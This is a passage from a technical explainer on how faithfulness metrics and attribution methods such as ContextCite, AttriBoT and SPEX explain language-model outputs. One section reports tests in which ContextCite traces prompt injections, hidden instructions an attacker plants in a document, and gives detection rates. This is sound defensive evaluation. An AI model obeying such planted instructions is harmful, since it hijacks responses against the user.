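Unlike a correlation, infidelity depends on the scale of the scores. A gradient of 2 points per thousand of income and a contribution of 100 points describe the same linear model, but they need different versions of I, so Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing the two kinds of score separately. Scale also matters when interpreting reported improvements. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* reports that, across three image networks, its method cut mean infidelity by factors of 2.8 to 5.5 relative to a gradient-based counterpart. The metric alone doesn't show how much of that came from a better scale and how much from a better choice of pixels.

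### Correlation with a fixed number of features removed

Faithfulness correlation, from *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020), also predicts the drop in output by adding up the scores of the removed features. The evaluator fixes a number n, draws random sets S of exactly n features, replaces them with baseline values and computes the Pearson correlation:

$$\mathrm{FC}_n = \mathrm{corr}_{S:\,|S| = n}\Big(\sum_{i \in S} \varphi_i,\; F(1, \dots, 1) - F(m_S)\Big)$$

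where m_S is the mask that removes the features in S. The paper notes that sampling may give an inaccurate estimate, because it covers only some of the possible sets. With 100 features and n = 10, there are about 17 trillion.

Because n is fixed, adding the same constant to every feature's score raises every sum by n times that constant and leaves the correlation unchanged. The metric therefore can't detect whether an irrelevant feature has a score of zero. RISE, which gives an irrelevant feature the average output instead of zero, gets exactly the same faithfulness correlation as the Banzhaf values. The linear datamodeling score can distinguish the two because its masks keep different numbers of features, so the constant adds more to the sum for some masks than for others.

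The metric can't be computed for the filter. All messages with the same number of suspicious words get the same output, so the drop is constant for any given n and the correlation is undefined.

*Sensitivity-n* applies the same idea at several values of n, with zero as the baseline. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) introduced it. As Yeh and colleagues describe it, the underlying requirement is stricter than a correlation, because the scores of any n features should add up to the drop in output when those features are removed.

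The filter shows why one list of scores usually can't meet this requirement at every n:

| Words removed (n) | Drop in output | Scores that add up to the drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 for each word (the leave-one-out scores) |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 for each word (here, the Banzhaf values) |
| 3 | 1 | Any scores that sum to 1, including the Shapley values |

Exact agreement at every n is possible only if the masked function has no interactions. For n = 1, the scores must equal the leave-one-out scores. For larger sets, the drop must then equal the sum of those scores, so no features can interact. In practice, the metric uses correlation instead of requiring exact agreement, so scores that are all twice as large as they should be still get a perfect result.

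Some procedures for choosing explanations implicitly use such a metric. In the United States, a lender that denies an application must tell the applicant the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* examines a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo developed. It groups related features into factors and gives as reasons the factors with the largest Shapley values, using an approved applicant as the reference.

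The paper shows that, for a fixed number of reasons, this ranks possible notices in the same order as a correlation over random masks. Each mask replaces some of the applicant's factors with those of the approved applicant. The correlation is between the share of the notice's factors that a mask replaces and the resulting fall in the predicted log-odds of default. The masks come from the Shapley kernel. With ten factors, 39% of the weight would fall on masks that replace one factor or all but one. A lender that adopts the procedure also adopts these masks, which may not suit the question an applicant would ask.

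### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two metrics for explanations that select a set R of important words. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in output when the words in R are removed, and *sufficiency* is the drop when everything except R is removed:

$$\mathrm{COMP}(R) = F(1, \dots, 1) - F(m_{\text{without } R})$$

$$\mathrm{SUFF}(R) = F(1, \dots, 1) - F(m_{\text{only } R})$$

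Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better. If an explanation scores each feature, R is usually the k highest-scoring features. DeYoung and colleagues also average the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

For each k, each metric uses one mask, determined by the explanation. The size of the explanation's scores doesn't matter, nor does the order of the features within R. Comprehensiveness at k = 1 is the top feature's leave-one-out score, so it is near zero if that feature is a retrieved document that repeats another. Sufficiency at k = 1 could be close to perfect for the same document, since that document alone may be enough for the model to produce the same output.

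*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* gives an example in which these two metrics and infidelity all disagree. An invented model with four features gives the full input a score of 20, and removing each feature on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Infidelity here uses only those four removals, and R is the top two features.

| Scores in the explanation | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
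|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each metric ranks a different explanation best. The leave-one-out scores in the first row predict every single removal exactly, but the model outputs only 1 when the input keeps just the two features they rank highest, so their sufficiency is poor. The comprehensiveness of 19 in the last row comes from the same masked input, because removing features 3 and 4 leaves features 1 and 2. Whenever both metrics use the same removal rule, the comprehensiveness of a set equals the sufficiency of the features outside it, so one model output can count in favour of one explanation and against another.

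Several other metrics are variants of these two:

- Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure the drop in the log-probability of the original response after removing the k highest-scoring sentences. At k = 1, no method can beat leave-one-out, which finds the sentence with the largest drop by trying them all.
- *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) counts how often the predicted class changes after removing or keeping the top features. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.51 may then count for nothing, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts in full. Some of the explanations it compares select whole spans of text, so it matches the number of altered tokens across methods and adds a baseline that picks tokens at random.
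- Kang and colleagues have the surrogate choose a mask. Among the masks that remove r features, they take the one for which the surrogate predicts the largest change, then measure the relative change in the model's output. This lets a surrogate with interactions choose features for their joint effect.
- The *prediction gap on important features* adds Gaussian noise to the top features instead of removing them and averages the absolute change in the prediction. Its counterpart for unimportant features adds noise to the rest and rewards a small change.

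### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve tracks the model's output as features are removed one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion curve starts with every feature removed and tracks the output as they are restored in the same order, so a larger area is better. Another common score, the *area over the perturbation curve*, averages the drop in output over the unaltered input and the first L removals. Samek and colleagues introduced this score, and in their main experiments each removal replaced a 9 × 9 pixel square with random values.

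With d features, a curve that removes one feature at a time uses d + 1 masks. For 100 features, that is 101 of the roughly 10³⁰ possible masks. Only the order of the features matters, and it determines which masks the curve uses.

For our sentence, removing "never" first gives outputs of 2, −2 and 0, and removing "fails" first gives 2, −1 and 0. The areas under these curves, divided by the number of steps, are −0.5 and 0, so ranking "never" first scores better on deletion. The curve for that ranking doesn't include the output for the sentence with "never" but without "fails". For the filter, every order gives 1, 1, 0 and 0, so every explanation gets the same deletion score.

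If the insertion and deletion curves use the same removal rule, inserting features in one order produces the same masks as deleting them in the reverse order. But the original versions, by Petsiuk and colleagues, use different rules. Deletion sets pixels to zero, while insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image. The two curves are therefore based on different masked functions, and the removal rule may be why a method does well on one but not the other.

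*From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) describes other choices that affect these curves. Evaluators usually remove features in groups to save time. Small groups require many runs of the model, and changing only a few pixels can have adversarial effects, but large groups give a coarse curve that makes methods hard to compare. Replacing pixels with zero may have no effect where the background is already black. Instead of measuring the area under the curve, some evaluators correlate the model's outputs with the explanation's total score for each group. The explanation still determines the masks, but the size of its scores now matters too.

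Metrics of this kind suit users who will act on a ranking. Someone who plans to delete the three most suspicious sentences from a context needs to know the effect of that exact deletion, which an average over random masks doesn't measure. But a good result on a few masks near the top of the ranking gives little evidence about the other scores.

### Average error and worst-case error

R², infidelity and the correlations all average over masks, so an error on a rare mask hardly affects them. The surrogate fitted at p = 0.9 has the best R² of the three under its own masks. Yet it predicts 0.67 for a message with one suspicious word, although the filter never flags such messages. Only 2.7% of the masks produce one.

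One can instead report the largest error over all allowed masks, which requires a list of those masks but no distribution over them. For the filter, the largest error is 0.67 for that surrogate, 0.33 for the Shapley values and 0.25 for the Banzhaf values.

Subhash and colleagues discuss the same choice between an average and a maximum, but for the stability of explanations when the input changes. A maximum can depend on a few isolated points that don't represent the rest of the region. An average is also easier to estimate, since random samples are enough, while a maximum requires a search.

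*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) uses both random and worst-case masks, but applies them to parts of a model instead of parts of its input. The method splits each weight matrix of a small language model (four layers, 67 million parameters) into a sum of simpler matrices. About 10,000 of these parts are in use, and the explanation for a position in a text is the set of parts that matter there, 205 on average.

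A second network gives each part an importance g between 0 and 1, and the mask for that part can take any value from g to 1. A part with importance 1 must be kept whole, and a part with importance 0 can be kept, scaled down or removed. If the importances are right, every allowed combination of masks should leave the model's output nearly unchanged. Within the range set by the explanation, the training procedure draws some masks uniformly at random and finds others by gradient ascent, which adjusts the masks step by step to change the output as much as possible.

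Bushnaq and colleagues require this of every combination because two parts can cancel each other out. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both matter. A test that removes all the supposedly unimportant parts at once would miss this. Sufficiency has the same weakness. If two sentences outside R push an answer in opposite directions, removing both may leave the answer unchanged, so the explanation can get a good score without mentioning either.

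The decomposed model does much better on random masks than on adversarial ones. Its average loss when predicting the next token is 2.84 under random masks, compared with 2.71 for the original model. This is less close than it looks, since the original model had already reached a loss of 2.84 after about 27% of its training compute. For adversarial masks, Bushnaq and colleagues report the KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities move from the original model's and is zero if they are identical:

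| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

They describe the decomposition as somewhat robust to about 20 steps and clearly not robust to 160 or more. They also say complete robustness might not be desirable. A search over thousands of adjustable parts can combine many tiny effects into a large one, and an explanation that ruled this out might have to mark nearly every part as important.

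Worst-case scores are also hard to measure in practice. A search can find a bad mask but can't rule out a worse one, so each figure in the table is only a lower bound on the true maximum. The figure at 320 steps is almost 50 times the one at 20. Gradient ascent works here because these masks can take values between 0 and 1. A word is either masked or kept, so a worst-case test of an input explanation has to search through combinations of words, and with 100 words it can try only a tiny fraction of them.

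## How are these explanations fitted and tested on language models?

For a language model, the masked function is usually the probability that the model gives its original response when parts of the input are missing. Each mask requires a run of the model, and a context can contain hundreds of sentences, so the number of masks matters a lot.

### ContextCite: one weight per sentence

ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al.) estimates how much each sentence of a context contributed to a chosen statement in the model's answer. For each mask, it keeps each sentence with probability 1/2, deletes the others and joins what is left. It then computes the probability p of the statement, given the shortened context, the question and the part of the answer before it.

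The surrogate predicts the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because a linear function can go outside the 0 to 1 range of a probability. The scale also affects whether sentences interact. Suppose the log-odds are −2 without two particular sentences, 1 with either and 4 with both. Each sentence adds 3, so there is no interaction. On the probability scale, whichever sentence is added first adds 0.61 and the other adds only 0.25, so they do interact.

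With masks m₁, …, m_K and F(m) for the log-odds, ContextCite chooses an intercept w₀ and weights w that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big(F(m_j) - w_0 - w \cdot m_j\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

This is the *LASSO*, a regression whose penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.01 throughout.

In ContextCite's main example, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and the method uses only 32 masks. With 98 weights and 32 data points, an ordinary regression can fit the data exactly in infinitely many ways. The LASSO can still find a good solution if few sentences matter, and here two sentences account for most of the response. The log-odds of the response fall into four clusters, one for each combination of keeping or removing those two sentences. Removing both has about the same effect as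 the sum of the effects of removing each one.

In theory, the number of masks needed grows in proportion to k log d, where d is the number of sentences and k is the number that matter. A longer context therefore requires few extra masks if k stays the same. To check that k is usually small, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed sentences one at a time. Even in long contexts, few removals changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two.

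### How well ContextCite did

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: news articles to summarise, questions about a Wikipedia article, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. They measured how much the statement's log-probability dropped when they removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences. They also measured the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random masks.

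With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat every baseline in the main test: leave-one-out, attention weights, gradient size, and the similarity between each sentence and the statement. More masks improved it further. Attention weights came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. Leave-one-out needs one model run per sentence, an average of 166 runs for the Wikipedia questions. No method can beat it when the test removes only one sentence, so ContextCite can only do better when the test removes several sentences or uses random masks.

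A smaller test on Llama-3-70B gave similar results. When the features were words instead of sentences, ContextCite still matched or beat the baselines, but its rank correlations were lower. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement may depend on many words, or that words interact more than sentences do.

ContextCite was also tested on prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to change the model's response. These tests are useful because the cause of the response is largely known.

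| Model and attack | Injection ranked first |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, handwritten instructions (20 examples) | 90% |
| Phi-3-mini, text optimised to cause a refusal (about 20 examples) | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B, optimised text around an instruction (91 examples) | 99% |

ContextCite was probably right in one apparent miss. Phi-3-mini had refused to summarise an article, and ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire, not to the injected text. The model also refused when the injection was removed. But a single hidden instruction that takes over the response is an easy case for a linear surrogate, because no other sentence has the same effect.

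Ordinary contexts can be harder because deleting one sentence can change the meaning of another. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, one sentence gives John's home city, the next gives Charlie's, and the third begins with "He", meaning Charlie. If the sentence about Charlie is deleted, "He" refers to John. ContextCite can also miss a source because of text already in the answer. If the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second statement follows from the first, so removing the birth date from the context may hardly affect the second statement.

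### Two documents that state the same fact

Suppose two retrieved documents both contain the answer to a question. The log-odds of the correct answer are 3 if the model sees at least one of them and −1 if it sees neither. (These numbers are invented.)

Removing either document alone changes nothing, so both leave-one-out scores are 0. Under uniform masks, each document is missing half of the time, and adding the other then raises the log-odds by 4, so each has an average effect of 2. The scores differ because leave-one-out measures a document's effect with the rest of the context present, while uniform masks remove a random half of the context on average.

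This explains how ContextCite can beat leave-one-out when each is used to select several sentences to remove. ContextCite gives both copies of the fact a high score, so removing its two top-scoring sentences lowers the log-odds by 4. Leave-one-out ranks both copies below any sentence with a slight effect of its own.

Uniform masks only help when few documents state the same fact. If k documents state it, each one makes a difference only when the other k − 1 are missing, so its weight is 4/2^(k−1). Under uniform masks, no linear surrogate can reach an R² above k/(2^k − 1).

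| Documents with the fact | Leave-one-out score | Weight under uniform masks | Shapley value | Highest linear R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.4 | 0.01 |

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect linear surrogates to fail when many sources repeat the same information, and they advise users to check the surrogate on a few masks held out from the fit. But with ten copies, only one mask in 1,024 removes them all. A set of 32 masks has a 3% chance of including one, so the check would usually miss the failure. The count of sentences that matter would miss it too, because it is measured by removing one sentence at a time.

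Suppose instead that the question requires both documents, as HotpotQA questions often do. The log-odds are 3 with both and −1 otherwise. Each document's leave-one-out score rises to 4, but its weight under uniform masks is still 2. A user therefore can't tell from ContextCite's weights whether either document alone is enough or both are necessary.

### AttriBoT: leave-one-out at lower cost

For someone who wants to know what happens if a single source disappears, leave-one-out is the right quantity, and its main problem is cost. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, take it as their target and approximate it with several shortcuts:

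- *Caching.* If two versions of a context begin with the same text, the model can reuse its computations for that text. In theory, this halves the work. In practice, it made the calculation about 1.6 times faster.
- *Whole paragraphs first.* AttriBoT removes each paragraph in turn, keeps the paragraphs with the largest effects, and tests individual sentences only within those.
- *A smaller model.* A small model from the same family computes the scores for the large model's response. On HotpotQA, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter one, and a 1-billion-parameter model still reached 0.88.
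- *Pruning.* The small model removes unimportant sources, and the large model scores the rest.

Together, these shortcuts can make the calculation more than 300 times faster. Computing the scores then takes about a thirtieth of the time the model takes to generate the response.

Liu and colleagues tested AttriBoT on three question-answering datasets, with Llama 3.1 70B as the main target model. They computed exact leave-one-out scores, used a statistical test to identify sources with unusually high scores, and measured how highly each method ranked those sources. AttriBoT matched ContextCite's accuracy with orders of magnitude less compute.

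This comparison shows that AttriBoT can estimate leave-one-out scores with little compute, but not that ContextCite estimates its own target badly. In the example with two copies of a fact, ContextCite would score lower for ranking both documents highly, because neither has a high leave-one-out score.

Redundancy can also affect AttriBoT's shortcuts. If two paragraphs state the same fact, removing either one alone has no effect, so the first step may discard both. If it keeps only one, that paragraph becomes the only source of the fact in the shortened context, and its sentences can get high scores even though their exact leave-one-out scores are zero.

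Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 on HotpotQA between the effect of removing a paragraph and the summed effects of removing its sentences. This suggests that sentences within a paragraph are rarely redundant in this dataset, but the correlation doesn't measure redundancy between paragraphs.

### SPEX: finding the interactions

A surrogate with interactions can distinguish the two document examples. In the Fourier form, where a document's sign s is −1 if it is present and +1 if it is missing, the log-odds are

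- 2 − s₁ − s₂ − s₁s₂ if either document is enough, and
- −s₁ − s₂ + s₁s₂ if both are necessary.

The single-document terms are identical, and the pair terms have opposite signs.

The important terms are hard to find when inputs are long. An input with 1,000 features has more than eight trillion subsets of up to five features, so a regression cannot include them all. SPEX, a method by Kang and colleagues, assumes that only a few coefficients are large and that these involve few features. It then chooses masks that reveal which coefficients are large.

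SPEX gives each feature a random eight-bit code. Each of the 256 possible eight-bit numbers defines a mask, which keeps a feature if the feature's code and that number share a 1 in an odd number of positions. A Fourier transform of the model's 256 outputs gives 256 totals. Each total is the sum of the coefficients of many subsets, and the codes determine which subsets share a total. If large coefficients are rare, many totals contain only one large coefficient.

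To identify the subset behind a large total, SPEX repeats the masked runs with a chosen group of features flipped, so that those kept before are removed and those removed before are kept. A coefficient changes sign if its subset contains an odd number of the flipped features. With two documents, flipping either one alone changes the sign of its own term and of the pair term, so only the pair term changes sign both times.

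SPEX uses an error-correcting code, of the kind used in digital communication, to choose which groups of features to flip, because flipping the features one by one would take too many runs. The code needs far fewer groups and tolerates some wrong signs. Once SPEX has identified a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the other totals that contain it, which may leave another large coefficient alone in its total. The procedure uses three sets of codes, and for an input with 500 features it takes 3 × 256 × 51 = 39,168 runs of the model.

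Kang and colleagues' 10,000 test masks are independent and uniform. Almost every fitting mask, taken alone, has the same distribution because the codes are random, but the fitting masks are not independent, since eight bits and a flip group determine every entry. The test therefore checks whether the surrogate generalises beyond this pattern, but not whether it holds for inputs with far more or far fewer features present than these masks have.

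### How much a linear surrogate leaves out

Kang and colleagues also estimated Banzhaf values by fitting a linear surrogate to uniform masks, and they compared this surrogate with SPEX on three datasets. The features are words in Sentiment, which consists mostly of film reviews, and in DROP, which contains questions that require counting or arithmetic on a passage. In HotpotQA, the features are sentences. The table gives the average R² on the random test masks.

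| Features in the input | Sentiment, linear | Sentiment, SPEX | DROP, linear | DROP, SPEX | HotpotQA, linear | HotpotQA, SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.84 | 1.00 | – | – | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| 16–31 | 0.75 | 0.97 | – | – | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 64–127 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 128–255 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.67 | – | – |
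| 256–511 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.48 | – | – |
| 512–1,023 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.55 | – | – |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | 0.71 | – | – | – | – |

On Sentiment, the linear surrogate leaves 16% of the variance unexplained for the shortest reviews and 41% for the longest. But as inputs get longer, the unexplained share falls from 71% to 52% on DROP and from 62% to 47% on HotpotQA. Length alone therefore doesn't determine how well a linear surrogate fits.

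The regressions had at least 20 masks per feature. By the usual formula for least squares, the limited number of masks would lower their R² by about 0.02 at most, so nearly all the unexplained variance must come from interactions between features.

The trends with length are less certain because each row contains different texts, with only 20 reviews per row for Sentiment and 100 examples in total for each of the other datasets. The models were also small, with DistilBERT used for Sentiment and a 3-billion-parameter Llama for the questions. The percentages may be quite different for the much larger models now in use.

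Differences in setup may explain why these results seem to conflict with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' finding that linear surrogates are often faithful. Both groups used HotpotQA, but Kang and colleagues explained a different model, replaced missing sentences with a placeholder instead of deleting them, and predicted the average log-probability per token of a short answer instead of the log-odds of a statement. Any of these choices can change the interactions. A surrogate can also have a high rank correlation but a modest R².

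SPEX has a higher R² than the linear surrogate in every row, but it leaves about half of the variance unexplained on some DROP inputs. Its perfect score on the shortest reviews is less impressive because an 11-word review has only 2,048 possible masks, fewer than the 16,128 runs SPEX is allowed for it.

The surrogates also have fewer nonzero coefficients as the reviews get longer, with an average of 370 for the shortest reviews and 82 for the longest. SPEX is probably missing more of the small coefficients in longer reviews, because it sorts coefficients into the same number of totals whatever the length of the input, and its R² falls as the inputs grow. The drop therefore doesn't show that the model itself gets simpler.

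Kang and colleagues also checked SPEX against human labels of the sentences needed to answer each HotpotQA question. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than other interaction methods did, and with fewer masks. In one context of 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences. The labels mark what a person needs to answer the question, though, which may differ from what the model used.

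Kang and colleagues also checked an explanation by editing the prompt. They gave the Llama model a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The last sentence added that pulling it might cause strain because "you haven't yet stretched". The model answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative weights to many words in the last sentence, although that sentence gives another reason not to pull the lever. When the researchers removed the sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%.

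### ProxySPEX: fewer runs of the model

Tens of thousands of runs per explanation are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many by also assuming that interactions are *hierarchical*. If three features have a large joint coefficient, some of the pairs and single features among them should have large coefficients too.

Researchers tested whether removing one feature from a subset with one of the largest coefficients leaves a subset whose coefficient is also among the largest. They used SPEX surrogates with an R² above 0.9 on 20 inputs each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. On average, more than 80% of the smaller subsets also had coefficients among the largest.

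That figure alone is weak evidence, because removing the only feature from a single-feature subset leaves the constant term, so single features nearly always pass. The filter that flags a message when at least two of three suspicious words are present would score exactly 80%, although it has a three-way interaction and no pair terms. A second measure is more convincing. It is the share of subsets that can be built up one feature at a time with every step among the largest coefficients, and it was nearly 100%.

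ProxySPEX exploits the hierarchy with *gradient-boosted trees*, a sum of many small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. It works as follows:

1. It draws uniform masks and runs the language model on them.
2. It fits the trees to the outputs, so that they act as a cheap stand-in for the model.
3. It computes the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough in the tests.
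4. If it improves the fit, a final regression adjusts these coefficients.

Trees suit hierarchical functions because they split on one feature at a time. After splitting on one document, a tree can show that a second document matters only when the first is missing. But this works only if the first split is useful on its own. If a filter flags messages that contain exactly one of two words, neither word has an average effect under uniform masks, so splitting on either one alone doesn't improve the fit. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that the trees did poorly in a simulation with five-way interactions and no smaller terms.

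For 100 features, the ProxySPEX tests used about 1,300 to 5,300 masks, compared with about 20,000 for SPEX. ProxySPEX was roughly 15% to 25% more faithful on average than a LASSO fit like ContextCite's, and it kept improving as masks were added after the linear fit had stopped. With this few masks, SPEX often did worse than the linear fit. ProxySPEX reduced running time less than it reduced the number of model runs, partly because fitting the trees takes time. It was about three times as fast as SPEX for DistilBERT and five times as fast for an image-and-text model.

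Butler and colleagues also applied the method to parts of a model, treating 96 attention heads in three layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama as features and setting the output of each removed head to zero. They fitted surrogates to the model's accuracy under 5,000 masks, used them to choose which heads to keep, and tested the smaller models on new history questions. The heads chosen by ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than those chosen by the linear fit, so the interactions helped in choosing heads as well as in predicting accuracy under random masks.

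### One surrogate, several scores

A Fourier surrogate contains enough information to compute many different attributions without running the model again. Butler and colleagues list ten conversions. If c_T is the coefficient of subset T, the main scores for feature i are as follows, with results for the two document examples:

| Score | Formula | Either document is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
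| Banzhaf value | −2c_i | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley value | −2 times the sum of c_T/\|T\| over subsets T that contain i and have an odd size | 2 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | 2 times the sum of (−1)^\|T\| c_T over all subsets T that contain i | 0 | 4 |
| Banzhaf interaction of the pair | 4c₁₂ | −4 | 4 |

*ProxySPEX* does not list the leave-one-out formula, but it can be derived by subtracting the surrogate's output without feature i from its output on the full input. For an interaction among the features in T, Kang and colleagues derive the correct Banzhaf formula, (−2)^|T| c_T. *ProxySPEX* lists −2c_T, which is correct only for single features.

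In these formulas, pair terms affect neither the Banzhaf nor the Shapley value, so the two can differ only if the model has interactions among three or more features. Leave-one-out uses every term that contains the feature, including pair terms.

These conversions are exact for the surrogate but only approximate for the model. The Banzhaf value depends on a single coefficient, which uniform masks estimate directly. The leave-one-out score sums many coefficients, including small ones the surrogate may have dropped, and compares two nearly complete inputs that uniform masks almost never produce. A surrogate with a good R² can therefore give an inaccurate leave-one-out score. If a user cares about only one document, running the model with and without it is safer.

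## Does the choice of test masks decide which method wins?

ContextCite and AttriBoT each did well on a test that matched its own target. Other comparisons may have the same weakness, in which case the winner is often just the method whose neighbourhood is closest to the test's.

### Every explanation fails somewhere

Han and colleagues prove a *no-free-lunch theorem* for explanations. It starts from a measure of how far the model f is from the class G of simple functions:

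$$d(f, G) = \min_{g \in G} \max_{x} \ell(f, g, x)$$

Here ℓ(f, g, x) is the loss at the input x. Each simple function has a largest loss over the inputs, and d(f, G) is the smallest of these largest losses. It is zero if the model itself belongs to the class.

We can calculate d for "Her acting never fails to impress", using linear surrogates and the four versions in which "never" and "fails" are each kept or missing. The interaction between the two words (the model's output with both, minus its outputs with each alone, plus its output with neither) is 5, while a linear surrogate's is zero. The surrogate's errors on the four versions, combined with the same signs, must add up to 5, so at least one error is 1.25 or more in size. The broad surrogate from earlier is off by exactly 1.25 on every version, so no linear surrogate can have a smaller worst error. With squared loss, d is about 1.56.

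The theorem states that if an explanation has a small loss everywhere in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its largest loss is at least d(f, G). To prove this, Han and colleagues take the input where the explanation does worst. The explanation's loss there can't be below d(f, G), because no function in the class has a smaller worst loss. They draw a straight line from the original input to this worst input and use the uniform distribution along the line as the new neighbourhood. With masks, any distribution that includes the worst mask will do. The narrow surrogate for our sentence is exact on three versions but off by 5 on the version with both words missing.

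The theorem has no force when d is zero. If the model is linear, one linear surrogate is exact on every neighbourhood.

Even when d is large, the neighbourhood where the surrogate fails may not matter in practice. Suppose a loan score rises linearly with income up to ten million and is flat after that. A linear surrogate is exact for every applicant the lender will ever see, but the theorem still gives a neighbourhood where it fails, by extending the line to an income of a billion.

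The theorem is also about the largest loss, whereas R² and infidelity are averages. The loss can stay close to zero until near the far end of the line in the proof, so its average can be small. A neighbourhood concentrated on the worst input would have a large average loss, but it would no longer surround the original input.

The theorem compares an explanation with a threshold, not with other explanations, so it doesn't imply that every method wins under some mask distribution. For the majority filter with three suspicious words, for example, the Banzhaf surrogate is off by 0.25 on every message and a surrogate that always predicts 0.5 is off by 0.5, so the Banzhaf surrogate wins under any mask distribution.

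If each of two surrogates is closer to the model on at least one test mask, an evaluator can make either one win by putting enough weight on the masks where it is closer. If one surrogate is closer on every mask, it wins under any weighting.

### Zeros against noise

Han and colleagues also illustrated the theorem with an experiment on two datasets. One was the World Health Organization data on life expectancy, and the other was 9,871 applications for home-equity loans, where the task is to predict whether the applicant kept up with payments. For each dataset they trained a linear or logistic regression and three small neural networks, and explained predictions for 100 test points.

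They then altered the k features that an explanation ranked highest, by setting them to zero or adding Gaussian noise, and measured the absolute change in the prediction. A larger change is better. They repeated the test with the k lowest-ranked features, where a smaller change is better.

The three masking methods did best when the test replaced features with zero, as did Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input. The scores from all five methods include multiplication by the input. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when the test added noise. Han and colleagues report the same pattern for both datasets, all the models, and both the highest- and lowest-ranked features.

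The pattern is clear, but the theorem can't be the whole reason for it, because it also appears for linear regression. There d is zero and a perfect linear explanation exists. An invented linear model, 10x₁ + 4x₂ at the input (0.1, 0.9), shows where the split comes from:

| Feature | Plain gradient | Score from a masking method | Change when set to zero | Typical change from noise (standard deviation 0.1) |
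|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 4 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.4 |

The gradient ranks x₁ first and scores better on the noise test, while the masking method ranks x₂ first and scores better on the zero test. Both describe the model perfectly, and anyone who knows the input can convert one list into the other. The methods measure different effects, and each test favours the method that measures the same effect as the test.

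The evidence from the neural networks is weaker than it could have been, because they were only slightly more accurate than the linear models (75% against 74% on the loan data). The experiment is good evidence that the type of change used in a test can determine which of these two groups of methods wins. But it provides little evidence about how the methods compare on models with strong interactions, which are the models the theorem is about.

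### The charge of circularity

A least-squares fit to uniform masks has, by definition, the highest R² on uniform masks of any linear surrogate. If a researcher fits such a surrogate to plenty of masks and compares it with Shapley values on that measure, the surrogate is certain to score higher.

Infidelity has the same property for every distribution an evaluator might pick. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the scores that minimise it, where I is the random change to the input:

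$$\varphi^* = \mathbb{E}[I I^\top]^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[I\,(f(x) - f(x - I))\big]$$

This is an ordinary regression, without an intercept, of the drops in output on the changes to the input. Since infidelity is a quadratic function of the scores, we can rewrite it for any explanation φ as

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\varphi) = \mathrm{INFD}(\varphi^*) + (\varphi - \varphi^*)^\top\, \mathbb{E}[I I^\top]\, (\varphi - \varphi^*)$$

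For a given model and input, the first term is the same for all explanations. The second is the explanation's weighted squared distance from φ*. Ranking explanations by infidelity is therefore the same as ranking them by this distance from φ*, which the evaluator determined by choosing the distribution of I.

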